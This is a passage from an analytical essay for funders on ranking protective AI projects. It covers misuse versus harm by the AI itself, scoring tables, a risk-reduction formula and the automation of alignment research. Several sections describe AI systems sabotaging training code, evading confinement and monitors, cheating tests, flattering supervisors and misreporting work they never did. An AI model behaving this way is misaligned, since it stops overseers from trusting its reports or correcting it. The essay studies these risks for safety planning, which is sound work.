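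The same split between thresholds and risk estimates suits a ranking. Capability thresholds can sort tasks into rough levels of danger. A rough risk estimate is worth attempting when two tasks tie or when a lot of money depends on the answer. Strategic payoff is a change in risk, so a danger estimate can be subtracted from it directly only if it is also in units of risk.

### Matheny's questions

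Jason Matheny directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, an interview, he explains that the standard questions for new research projects did not ask how competitors would respond to a technology. He added others, which included these:

- How long would a major rival state take to weaponise the technology after learning about it, and how long would a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s take?
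- If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would we regret having developed it?
- How could foreign intelligence services misinterpret the programme?
- Can we develop defences before the offensive uses, or alongside them?
- Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?

The question about states and terrorists takes into account how long an attacker would need to use a capability, which most capability thresholds leave out. Suppose a state could turn a stolen biological design tool into a weapon within six months, while a terrorist group would need ten years because it lacks laboratories and trained staff. Defenders would have years to prepare for the terrorists but very little time for the state. The two times may be much closer for hacking tools, because an attacker with enough computing power can start using a stolen model almost at once.

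Matheny also thinks officials overestimate their ability to keep secrets. He would assign at least a 10% probability to the theft of an advanced classified technology. A plan to keep a model secret, or to give it only to trusted defenders (differential access), should therefore lower the model's misuse score, but not to zero. In an earlier interview, The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk, High Payoff Research*, he described asking programme managers whether they would regret an invention if they could not be sure it would stay secret. This is a good first question because it takes a minute to ask and can expose a bad project early.

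These questions were written for technologies that people use, so they cover only misuse. Harm that an AI causes while pursuing its own aims needs a separate score.

### Misuse and harmful action by the AI itself

A task can score low on one kind of danger and high on the other. A narrow program that designs viral proteins might be very useful to a bioterrorist even though it can't plan or act. An AI that approves changes to the code used to train its successors may be of no use to a terrorist, but if it had aims of its own, it could pass them on to those successors.

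The second kind of danger may require little skill, because much of it comes from the job people give the AI. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI systems used widely inside major AI companies, because these systems could manipulate the training of later models or the evidence that those models are safe.

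Autonomy can be confused with a system acting on its own aims. Liu and colleagues distinguish hacking in which AI helps a person from hacking in which AI carries out the whole attack. Both are misuse if a person ordered the attack. A system counts as acting on its own aims only when it does something harmful that the people directing it did not want, however many steps it takes alone. An autonomous system can pose both dangers, so it may need a high score for misuse and another for acting on its own aims.

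Misuse and harmful action by the AI also need different safeguards. Checking users' identities and blocking dangerous requests reduce misuse, but they do little about an AI that sabotages its own developer. Developers need to address that by restricting what the AI can access, monitoring what it does and having people review its work. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were much less developed than they should be and were often only plans for research. A high score for harmful action by the AI is therefore currently harder to reduce than a high score for misuse.

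### Subtracting what is already available

A protective task's danger score should include only the danger the task adds. A project that uses an unmodified model anyone can download adds almost nothing to misuse, even if the model is dangerous. If the project has to train a more capable model, the score should include the difference between that model and what attackers already have.

Companies use different baselines for this comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google sets its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline in its threshold for new kinds of weapons. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards,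 Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

A funder choosing the next project is right to compare its danger with what exists today, because past releases cannot be undone. The comparison has a serious weakness, though: if ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even as the total becomes large. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. The remedy is to record the total danger as well as the added danger, because the total shows when the added danger has fallen only because everyone else has become more reckless.

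When the danger is harmful action by the AI itself, the fair baseline to subtract is instead the access that AI systems already have in the same organisation. A public model with the same skill does not make it safer to let an AI approve training code, because the public model has no access to that code.

### Three common errors

Even a perfect measure of general capability would not show whether a model is better at hacking or at virology. A ranking that relies on one may give two unrelated tasks the same danger score because both "need a frontier model". Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, is one such measure. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people, and suggested measuring capability by perplexity alongside other tests. The company called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI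 proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Another error is to score the tool and overlook the general model beneath it. The model behind the treaty-drafting assistant, for example, could also manipulate the negotiators. Google points out that someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, may be able to remove its safeguards and use any dangerous capability it has. Arguing that a product is safe because its instructions or interface allow only one kind of request is a sign of this mistake. The scorer should ask what a thief could do with the weights. If developers trained a small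 model from scratch for one narrow job, a thief may be able to do very little with it, in which case a low score is fair.

People also confuse a dangerous skill with dangerous access. OpenAI separated the two when it described what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". Running a skilled hacking model on an isolated computer takes away its access, but anyone who steals the model still gets the skill. The modest system with the passwords to a power grid has dangerous access but little skill. A scorer has probably mixed up the two if the misuse score falls when someone disconnects the model from the network, or if a weak model gets a low score whatever it controls. Skill and access are not fully independent, because a model that is good enough at hacking can obtain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long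 periods might bypass the systems that confine and monitor it.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a funder considering "AI to secure an AI company" splits it into three tasks: sorting security alerts for human staff, searching the company's software for unknown flaws, and approving changes to the code that trains new models. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (no realistic route to catastrophe) through 2 (close to a published threshold) to 4 (past the highest published threshold). For simplicity, assume that no AI at the company has this kind of access yet, so nothing needs to be subtracted from the last column.

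| Task | Misuse, total | Already public | Misuse, added | Harmful action by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort security alerts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search for unknown flaws | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Approve changes to training code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Sorting alerts needs little skill, and staff can check a sample of the results. Searching for flaws needs a model that could also attack other companies, though in this example attackers already have something nearly as good. The search scores 3 for harmful action by the AI because such a model might break out of the machine it runs on. Approving training code needs only ordinary programming skill, but it gives the AI a chance to corrupt every later model.

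If the funder averaged the last two columns, searching for flaws and approving code would both score 2, which would hide that they need different safeguards. The search tool needs a well-isolated computer and protection against theft. The code reviewer needs a person to make the final decision. If the AI only comments on changes and an engineer approves them, its score for harmful action might fall from 4 to 2. The funder would then have to check whether that weaker version still protects the company enough to matter.

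The subtraction is crude, because the step from 3 to 4 may add far more harm than the step from 0 to 1. The result also depends on when it is calculated. If a public model reached level 4 next month, the added misuse score for the search tool would drop to 0, even though the total would stay at 4 and the world would be more dangerous.

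## How to estimate the risk a task removes

The simplest way to estimate strategic payoff is to start with the whole of a risk and work out how much of it one project could remove. The estimate needs five numbers:

- The size of the risk is the chance of the catastrophe over a fixed period, such as the next ten years, if nobody did the task.
- The share of paths is the part of that risk that would arrive by a route the task addresses.
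- The fraction stopped is how often the task would prevent the catastrophe on those routes if people were using it.
- The chance of adoption in time is the probability that people will be using it before the threat arrives.
- The counterfactual share is the part of that chance that would not exist without the project.

Multiplying the five numbers gives the risk removed. The funder then subtracts any risk the task adds:

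*payoff = (size of risk × share of paths × fraction stopped × chance of adoption in time × counterfactual share) − added risk*

The last two factors are easy to mix up. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of being in use on time if the funder pays for it and a 35% chance otherwise. The project deserves credit for 15 of the 50 percentage points, so the counterfactual share is 0.3.

### Two invented cases

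We can compare an AI that watches hospital records for outbreaks with one that reads every change to the code that trains new models and flags signs of sabotage for an engineer to judge. For the first, we assume a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic causes a catastrophe within ten years. For the second, we assume a 10% chance that people lose control of AI over the same period.

| | Outbreak alerts | Training-code checks |
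|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 2% | 10% |
| Share of paths | 0.4, since some diseases spread too fast for hospital records to help | 0.1, since most routes to losing control don't involve sabotaged training code |
| Fraction stopped | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of adoption in time | 0.5, since many hospitals must agree to share records | 0.9, since AI companies already review their code |
| Counterfactual share | 0.3, since health agencies might buy a similar tool anyway | 0.6 |
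| Risk removed | 0.06 percentage points | 0.27 percentage points |

The code checker comes out 4.5 times as valuable, but its lead comes from the first row. The other four factors multiply to 0.03 for the alerts and 0.027 for the code checks. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 2% would estimate that the code checker removes 0.054 percentage points of risk, slightly less than the alerts. Two funders with the same view of how the tools work could therefore choose to build different ones.

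Neither figure subtracts the risk that a task might add. If engineers trusted the code checker and became careless, adding 0.05 points of risk, its payoff would fall to 0.22 points. The same added risk would cancel most of the payoff from the outbreak alerts. A funder who subtracts a harm here should not count it again in the danger score.

Small errors in the factors also compound. If each of the last four factors for the outbreak alerts could be half or twice the value in the table, the payoff could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.96 points. The ends of that range are unlikely, because all four errors would have to point the same way. Even so, a fourfold error would be unsurprising, and it could nearly close the 4.5-fold gap between the two tools. A gap of that size is a reason to check the factors more closely before choosing.

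### How large the risks are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, estimates the first factor. The study had three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which let them express uncertainty.

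They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. These are the average chances of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for four of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
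| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (races to develop or deploy AI) | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

In each row the measures remove roughly half of the risk. A funder can use these estimates to check optimistic claims. The experts expected the whole package of practical measures to cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine points, so anyone who expects a single AI tool to cut it by eight expects nearly as much from that tool as the experts did from the whole package. The estimates aren't a strict limit, because an ambitious project might go beyond what the participants had in mind.

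The study can't supply the remaining factors. It deliberately described the measures only briefly, so participants may have imagined quite different policies, and it did not ask which measures would work. The larger falls may mean that some risks are easier to reduce, that people are already working on them, or only that the estimates started higher and had more room to fall. The rows also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either of the first two, so adding the percentages would count some catastrophes twice.

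There is also a good case for using smaller numbers. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although they used a stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one case required 800 million deaths instead of one million. A funder should therefore choose a definition before using a published estimate, because using the probability of a million-death disaster to justify work on human extinction would greatly overstate the benefit.

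### Following a risk step by step

To estimate the share of paths, a funder has to say what the paths are. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. In an attack on a power grid, the initial harm might be a blackout and the wider damage might be deaths in hospitals.

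People can step in before any of these stages. Developers can decline to build a capability or restrict access to it. After it has spread, society can make attacks harder or more expensive to attempt, stop them from succeeding, or limit the damage. A measure near the end of the chain often covers more paths. For example, spare transformers help after any attack that damages transformers, while training staff to spot fraudulent emails helps only against attackers who send them. Late measures let some harm happen, so a funder counting catastrophes should count one as a success only when it keeps the damage below the chosen threshold.

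Once the paths are clear, it is possible to put numbers on them. The most detailed recent method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, lay out six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages an attempt must get through, and the damage if it succeeds.
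3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI skill, usually scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by drawing values from the experts' ranges many times, which produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

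The rules for combining stages are useful even without running the full model. If an attack needs four stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. Halving the chance at any one stage halves the attack's overall chance of success. But if an attacker can try two alternative ways into a network and each works half the time, at least one works 75% of the time. Closing one of them completely lowers that to 50%, which cuts the risk by only a third.

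Repeated attempts weaken a defence in a similar way. If an attacker runs a campaign of 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. A tool that halves the success rate to 5% lowers this to about 64%. The tool stops half of the successful attempts but only about a quarter of the successful campaigns. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, the second figure belongs in the payoff formula.

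So far SaferAI has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. In one check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than predicting real losses. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also experimented with having language models make the estimates.

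The method's biggest weakness for catastrophic risk is that it probably underestimates rare and extreme losses, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. They also admit that the method is biased towards attacks resembling past ones, which they consider acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months. A funder interested in unprecedented disasters should use the step-by-step structure, which shows where a defence would matter most, but trust the totals much less.

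### When multiplication misleads

The formula evaluates each task separately, but real defences are used in groups, and their effects can overlap or depend on each other.

If two AI checkers each miss 10% of sabotage attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attempts get past both. But the checkers may share a weakness, perhaps because a developer built both from the same AI model. If that weakness causes half of each checker's misses, about 5% of attempts get past both. Murray and colleagues account for this by adding the shared cause to their risk model as a separate item that affects several stages at once.

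When tasks overlap, funders also can't add up the risk each would remove on its own. If the checkers each stop 90% of a 10% risk, either one alone removes nine percentage points, but together they can't remove 18. After the first has removed nine, the second removes another 0.9 points if their mistakes are unrelated and about 0.5 if they share the weakness. Funders should therefore recalculate how much risk each remaining task would remove every time they choose one.

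The risk a task removes is harder to estimate when attackers can switch from a well-defended domain to a weaker one, such as from software to biology. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) call the extreme case the single domain theorem: if winning one domain is enough to take over, losing that domain defeats the whole defence. They favour many imperfect layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses, but layers help only if the attacker has to get through them.

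How much this lowers a task's benefit depends on the attackers. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time through biology and 40% through software, and a new tool cuts the success rate through software to 10%.

| What attackers do | Chance of success before the tool | Chance of success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weakest domain and attack only there | 60% | 60% |
| Try both domains, with unrelated results | 76% | 64% |
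| Half can use only biology and half only software | 50% | 35% |

The tool is useless against the attackers in the top row but quite useful against those in the bottom row. A very capable AI seeking power would probably be more like the attackers in the top row, because it could choose among many methods. Terrorist groups with narrow skills are more like those in the bottom row. An improvement in software security may therefore do more to protect against misuse than against a takeover by AI.

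The theorem is close to true by definition, since it assumes that one victory is enough. The disagreement is over whether any single domain meets that condition. Otto.barten and Martin don't know how strong an ability would have to be, though they consider an extremely deadly biological weapon a plausible candidate. They also point out that a defensive AI that obeys its owners must stay within the law, while an attacker can steal money and break into computers. Estimates of the fraction stopped should therefore assume that the defender obeys the law.

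Some tasks have the opposite problem and seem to add little until others are in place. Forethought's three steps of seeing a threat, agreeing on a response and carrying it out all have to go well. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of going well without an AI tool and an 80% chance with a good one. With no tools, all three steps go well 0.8% of the time. One tool raises this to 3.2%, and all three raise it to 51%. Scoring each tool separately and adding the gains gives about 7 percentage points, although the three together add about 50.

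In such a case, it makes sense to score the whole package before looking for the missing piece. If the other two tools already exist, the third raises the chance of success from about 13% to 51%. A forecasting tool could score low in a country whose government ignores forecasts and high in one that has a working plan and lacks only warning.

### Arriving before the threat

Both adoption and the counterfactual share depend on timing. A short lead matters most when it means a defence arrives before the dangerous capability it counters rather than after it. Forethought adds that AI may improve a lot in a few months, so a tool that keeps up with the best models could be much stronger than one that lags behind.

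Suppose companies would deliver a defence in month 18 and a special project could deliver it in month 12. If the threat arrives after month 18, the defence is ready in either case and the project achieves nothing. If the threat arrives before month 12, the project shortens people's exposure by six months. If the threat arrives between those dates, the defence is ready in time only because of the project. The chance of this is 10% if the threat is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, and 50% if it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the second year. The value of saving six months therefore depends heavily on when people expect the threat, so claims that a task is urgent should state that date.

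A project can save time without improving AI. Forethought suggests building simpler interfaces, earning users' trust and preparing institutions so that they can adopt a tool as soon as models are good enough. It also suggests collecting specialised data in advance. For the outbreak alerts, an early agreement among hospitals to share records might raise the chance of adoption more than a better model would.

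One objection is that markets would build useful tools anyway. Forethought's appendices treat this as a serious objection and add two related ones. Public-spirited investment may displace private investment, so that the tool develops much as it would have otherwise. Automation may also make today's hard work very easy to repeat later, or a new generation of AI may make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation software.

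Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at a crucial time. Funders can also pick work that markets neglect or that will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for living things to grow. To avoid building something that soon becomes obsolete, they can aim for near-term benefits or invest in good datasets, which should outlast software written around one model.

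These replies make a speed-up plausible, but they don't show that it would be large. Choosing tools that markets neglect also raises the counterfactual share but can lower the chance of adoption. Companies often neglect a tool because nobody will pay for it, and people who won't pay for it may not use it either. The best prospects are tools whose users want them but can't pay, or whose benefits go mostly to people other than the buyer. In the second case, somebody may have to subsidise use as well as development.

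Protective work could also bring dangerous AI closer. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small for peripheral tools such as negotiation assistants, because their success might attract investment to AI in general but would also draw talented people away from more central work. For tools that do speed up AI research, it would compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with the benefit of the extra time to prepare if nobody built it.

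The formula can include this comparison under added risk. Suppose each month that dangerous AI arrives earlier adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. A tool that brings it forward by two weeks then adds about 0.05 points. That would cancel most of the risk reduction from the outbreak alerts but less than a fifth of the reduction from the code checks. People disagree strongly about how much risk a lost month adds, so Forethought is right that no single answer will satisfy everyone. Writing down an estimate at least lets readers check whether the disagreement changes the ranking.

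### More AI labour does not always mean more protection

Defenders may not stop far more threats even if AI makes them ten times as productive. The best evidence on this comes from software, where AI already does much of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier.

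The effects shrank at each stage of production. With autocomplete and two generations of coding agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 180% more sets of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

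Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code before release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight, doubling the AI's output raises the final output by about 21%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to finish the work.

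The study was not an experiment, and software may differ from other fields. It also had only indirect evidence about quality, so some of the new apps may have gone unused because they were poor or because people had not yet found them. The bottleneck could ease if AI takes over more of the reviewing. But protective tasks can face the same problem. If the hospital AI sends ten times as many alerts to the same epidemiologist, the fraction of outbreaks stopped may barely change. A funder should estimate that fraction from the outbreaks contained, not the alerts sent.

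A survey of 637 scientists is consistent with this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists believe AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% of scientists in the same survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These are the scientists' own impressions, and the survey may have included too many frequent AI users because it recruited through online panels.

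Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking is easier in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof against formal rules, than in biology, where someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does. Hall quotes the Stanford scientist James Zou, who thinks automated laboratories can still handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

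Two protective tasks that save the same number of research hours can reduce risk by very different amounts, depending on how their results are tested. If software can test the results, most of the time saved may help reduce risk. If every result has to wait for a laboratory, paying for more laboratory space may reduce risk more than paying for a better model.

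## Automating alignment research

Carlsmith puts alignment research first among the jobs for AI, and AI systems already do parts of it well, such as writing code, running experiments and comparing scores. Somebody then has to judge whether the results show that the next AI system will be safe, and mistakes in that judgement are much harder to notice than mistakes in code. The danger of the capability needed and the reduction in catastrophic risk therefore both depend on how much of the research people hand over to AI.

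### Four levels of automation

1. Assistance. People choose the questions and the methods, while AI writes code, launches experiments and looks for bugs.
2. Unaided empirical projects. A person sets a measurable goal, such as making a model lie less often on a set of tests. AI proposes methods, tries them and builds on the results for hours or days.
3. Research at the level of top experts. AI does all the thinking that alignment research involves at least as well as the best people, including the choice of what to study. The alignment researcher Jan Leike described such a system in 2022 as a minimum viable product for alignment, which Carlsmith shortens to "alignment MVP".
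4. Safety decisions. AI decides whether the next system is safe enough to build and use, and people no longer contribute much to the safety or quality of the work.

Carlsmith separates the last two. Even a system that outperforms every human researcher could work under supervision, with people reading its results as they appear and stepping in when they see a problem. Leaving the decisions to AI may require little more capability from the system, but it removes that supervision.

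### How people can check the work

Much of alignment research can be checked by experiment. For example, researchers can test a training method meant to make models lie less by training a model with it and counting the lies. Carlsmith thinks this kind of work looks like ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, so he is optimistic about automating it.

Formal proof gives an even stricter check, and AI is already very good at writing proofs that a computer can verify. But a proof that a model is honest would need a mathematical definition of honesty, and verifying the proof wouldn't show whether that definition is right. Proofs that software is secure have the same limit.

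Conceptual research has neither check. One conceptual question is whether a model that behaves well with little power would still behave well with a lot. People mostly have to judge answers by thinking and arguing about them, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak form of evaluation.

Experts agree only moderately about which research is worth doing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, with experienced researchers choosing the better proposal in each pair. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, it estimates that other human researchers would match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement may be lower on purely conceptual work, which TASTE doesn't cover.

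Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that experiments settle as much as Carlsmith hopes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they point out that developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and wait to see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge what this implies about its behaviour elsewhere. That judgement requires conceptual reasoning, even if every experiment was sound.

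Combining the results is hard too. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that doubles the odds that a new model has no hidden aims. If the odds start even and the papers are independent, the chance of hidden aims falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of hidden aims is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. The overall assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

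### The case for a very high payoff

The main argument for automating alignment research is that human researchers alone may not finish the work before superintelligence arrives. Suppose it would take 500 researcher-years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and 100 people are working on it. They need five years. If AI speeds up capabilities research so much that superintelligence arrives in two, they will have done 40% of the work. AI labour equal to another 150 researchers would let them finish in time.

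Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of the alignment problem by how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to align a superintelligence. He now thinks this was the wrong question, because people could first build an alignment MVP and then use its help. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so this approach can succeed wherever humans could succeed unaided. It might also succeed in other cases, since people might be able to build a trustworthy expert-level researcher even if they could not build an aligned superintelligence on their own.

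This is a good argument that the route can work, but it doesn't show that the route is safer. An alignment MVP that seems trustworthy but isn't could mislead people who would have been more cautious without it. The time argument is also limited, because if some of the 500 researcher-years consist of experiments that take three years to run, extra labour won't finish them in two. Carlsmith considers this kind of practical failure extremely serious, along with companies not giving the work enough computing power, money or staff.

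How much an extra project helps also depends on what companies will do anyway. They already spend heavily on coding agents, so a charity that paid for a slightly better one would probably change little. Alignment has needs of its own that may get less attention. Carlsmith points out that the field is young, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and that AI tends to do better at tasks where people have made a specific effort. The share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway may be much larger for collecting examples of good alignment research, or building tests for failures that nobody yet measures, than for general coding help.

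### What current systems can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company report from November, gives the most detailed figures on everyday research. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

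These figures cover AI research in general, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may also come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. In the same article, staff who worked on the early training of the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, while those who worked on safety monitoring credited every idea they named to people. OpenAI therefore seems to have reached the first level of automation and part of the second, but not the third.

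Two trials at Anthropic directly tested AI on alignment research. In the first, from April 2026, nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the student reaches its full ability. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could get 80%, a score of 0.5 means the student gets 70%.

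Anthropic reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method did not transfer reliably. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, it scored 0.94 on new mathematical tasks but only 0.47 on code. When Anthropic applied it to one of its own commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

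The second trial, in August, was broader and better protected against this problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents searched the literature, proposed methods and trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time. They shared results and continued for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the small model's other abilities, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

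The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They improved results on all ten hidden tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much stronger evidence of real improvement than a rise in the scores the agents could see.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AI method was usually the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.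 Chen and colleagues reasonably argue from this result for dividing the work, with AI trying many methods and people choosing the tests and refining what works. This could be very good value, since an agent costs roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

In a smaller study, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This comes closer to the eventual goal of using each model to align its successor. However, the agent was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that the researchers used to judge its work, so part of the gain may reflect a good fit to the audit. The paper also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and this narrower title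 suits the evidence better, because an agent can only improve scores for failures that people already know how to measure.

AI systems do much worse when they have to produce a whole piece of research. Inc. Russia describes a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because the AI described work it had not done. The count is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems tested, judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. The problems were not about alignment, but a system that misreports its own physics experiments might well do the same in safety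 research, where the error could do more harm.

### Why the required skill is dangerous

Alignment research and capabilities research share many tasks, such as thinking of a change to a model, writing the code, training the model and measuring the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." An automated alignment researcher can also do capabilities research. If someone replaced the deception tests in the August trial with tests of hacking skill, the agents could probably search for ways to raise the hacking scores with few other changes to the setup.

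Automation may help capabilities research more than safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety is harder to measure, partly because a model might hide its bad behaviour. An agent needs a score to work towards, and capabilities research has plenty of good ones. The paper adds that researchers who save time by using AI could spend it on capabilities. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI found that the human effort it could document in safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, which was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. However, this does not show how much of the AI labour went to safety.

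The best research models are also dangerous in other ways. According to OpenAI documents that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it also meets the Critical threshold for hacking. Anyone who uses a model this good at research will therefore have to protect it against theft and misuse, even if it works only on alignment.

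Less capable agents can do some of the work, though. The August trial used Claude Opus 4.8, and the study of successors used the weaker Sonnet 5. For problems with a clear score, trying many methods can partly make up for weaker judgement. This is harder with conceptual problems, because nobody can quickly tell which of 150 attempts is best.

### Carlsmith's three objections

The three objections that Wentworth criticised as categories concern evaluation, sabotage and dangerous options for the AI. Carlsmith has a reply to each.

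Evaluation can fail even if the AI has no hidden aims. An AI may cheat on a test, tell its supervisors what they want to hear, or produce work too unfamiliar for them to judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors could be harder to catch than human ones. If developers train an AI on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that designs a test for hidden aims and stores it in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

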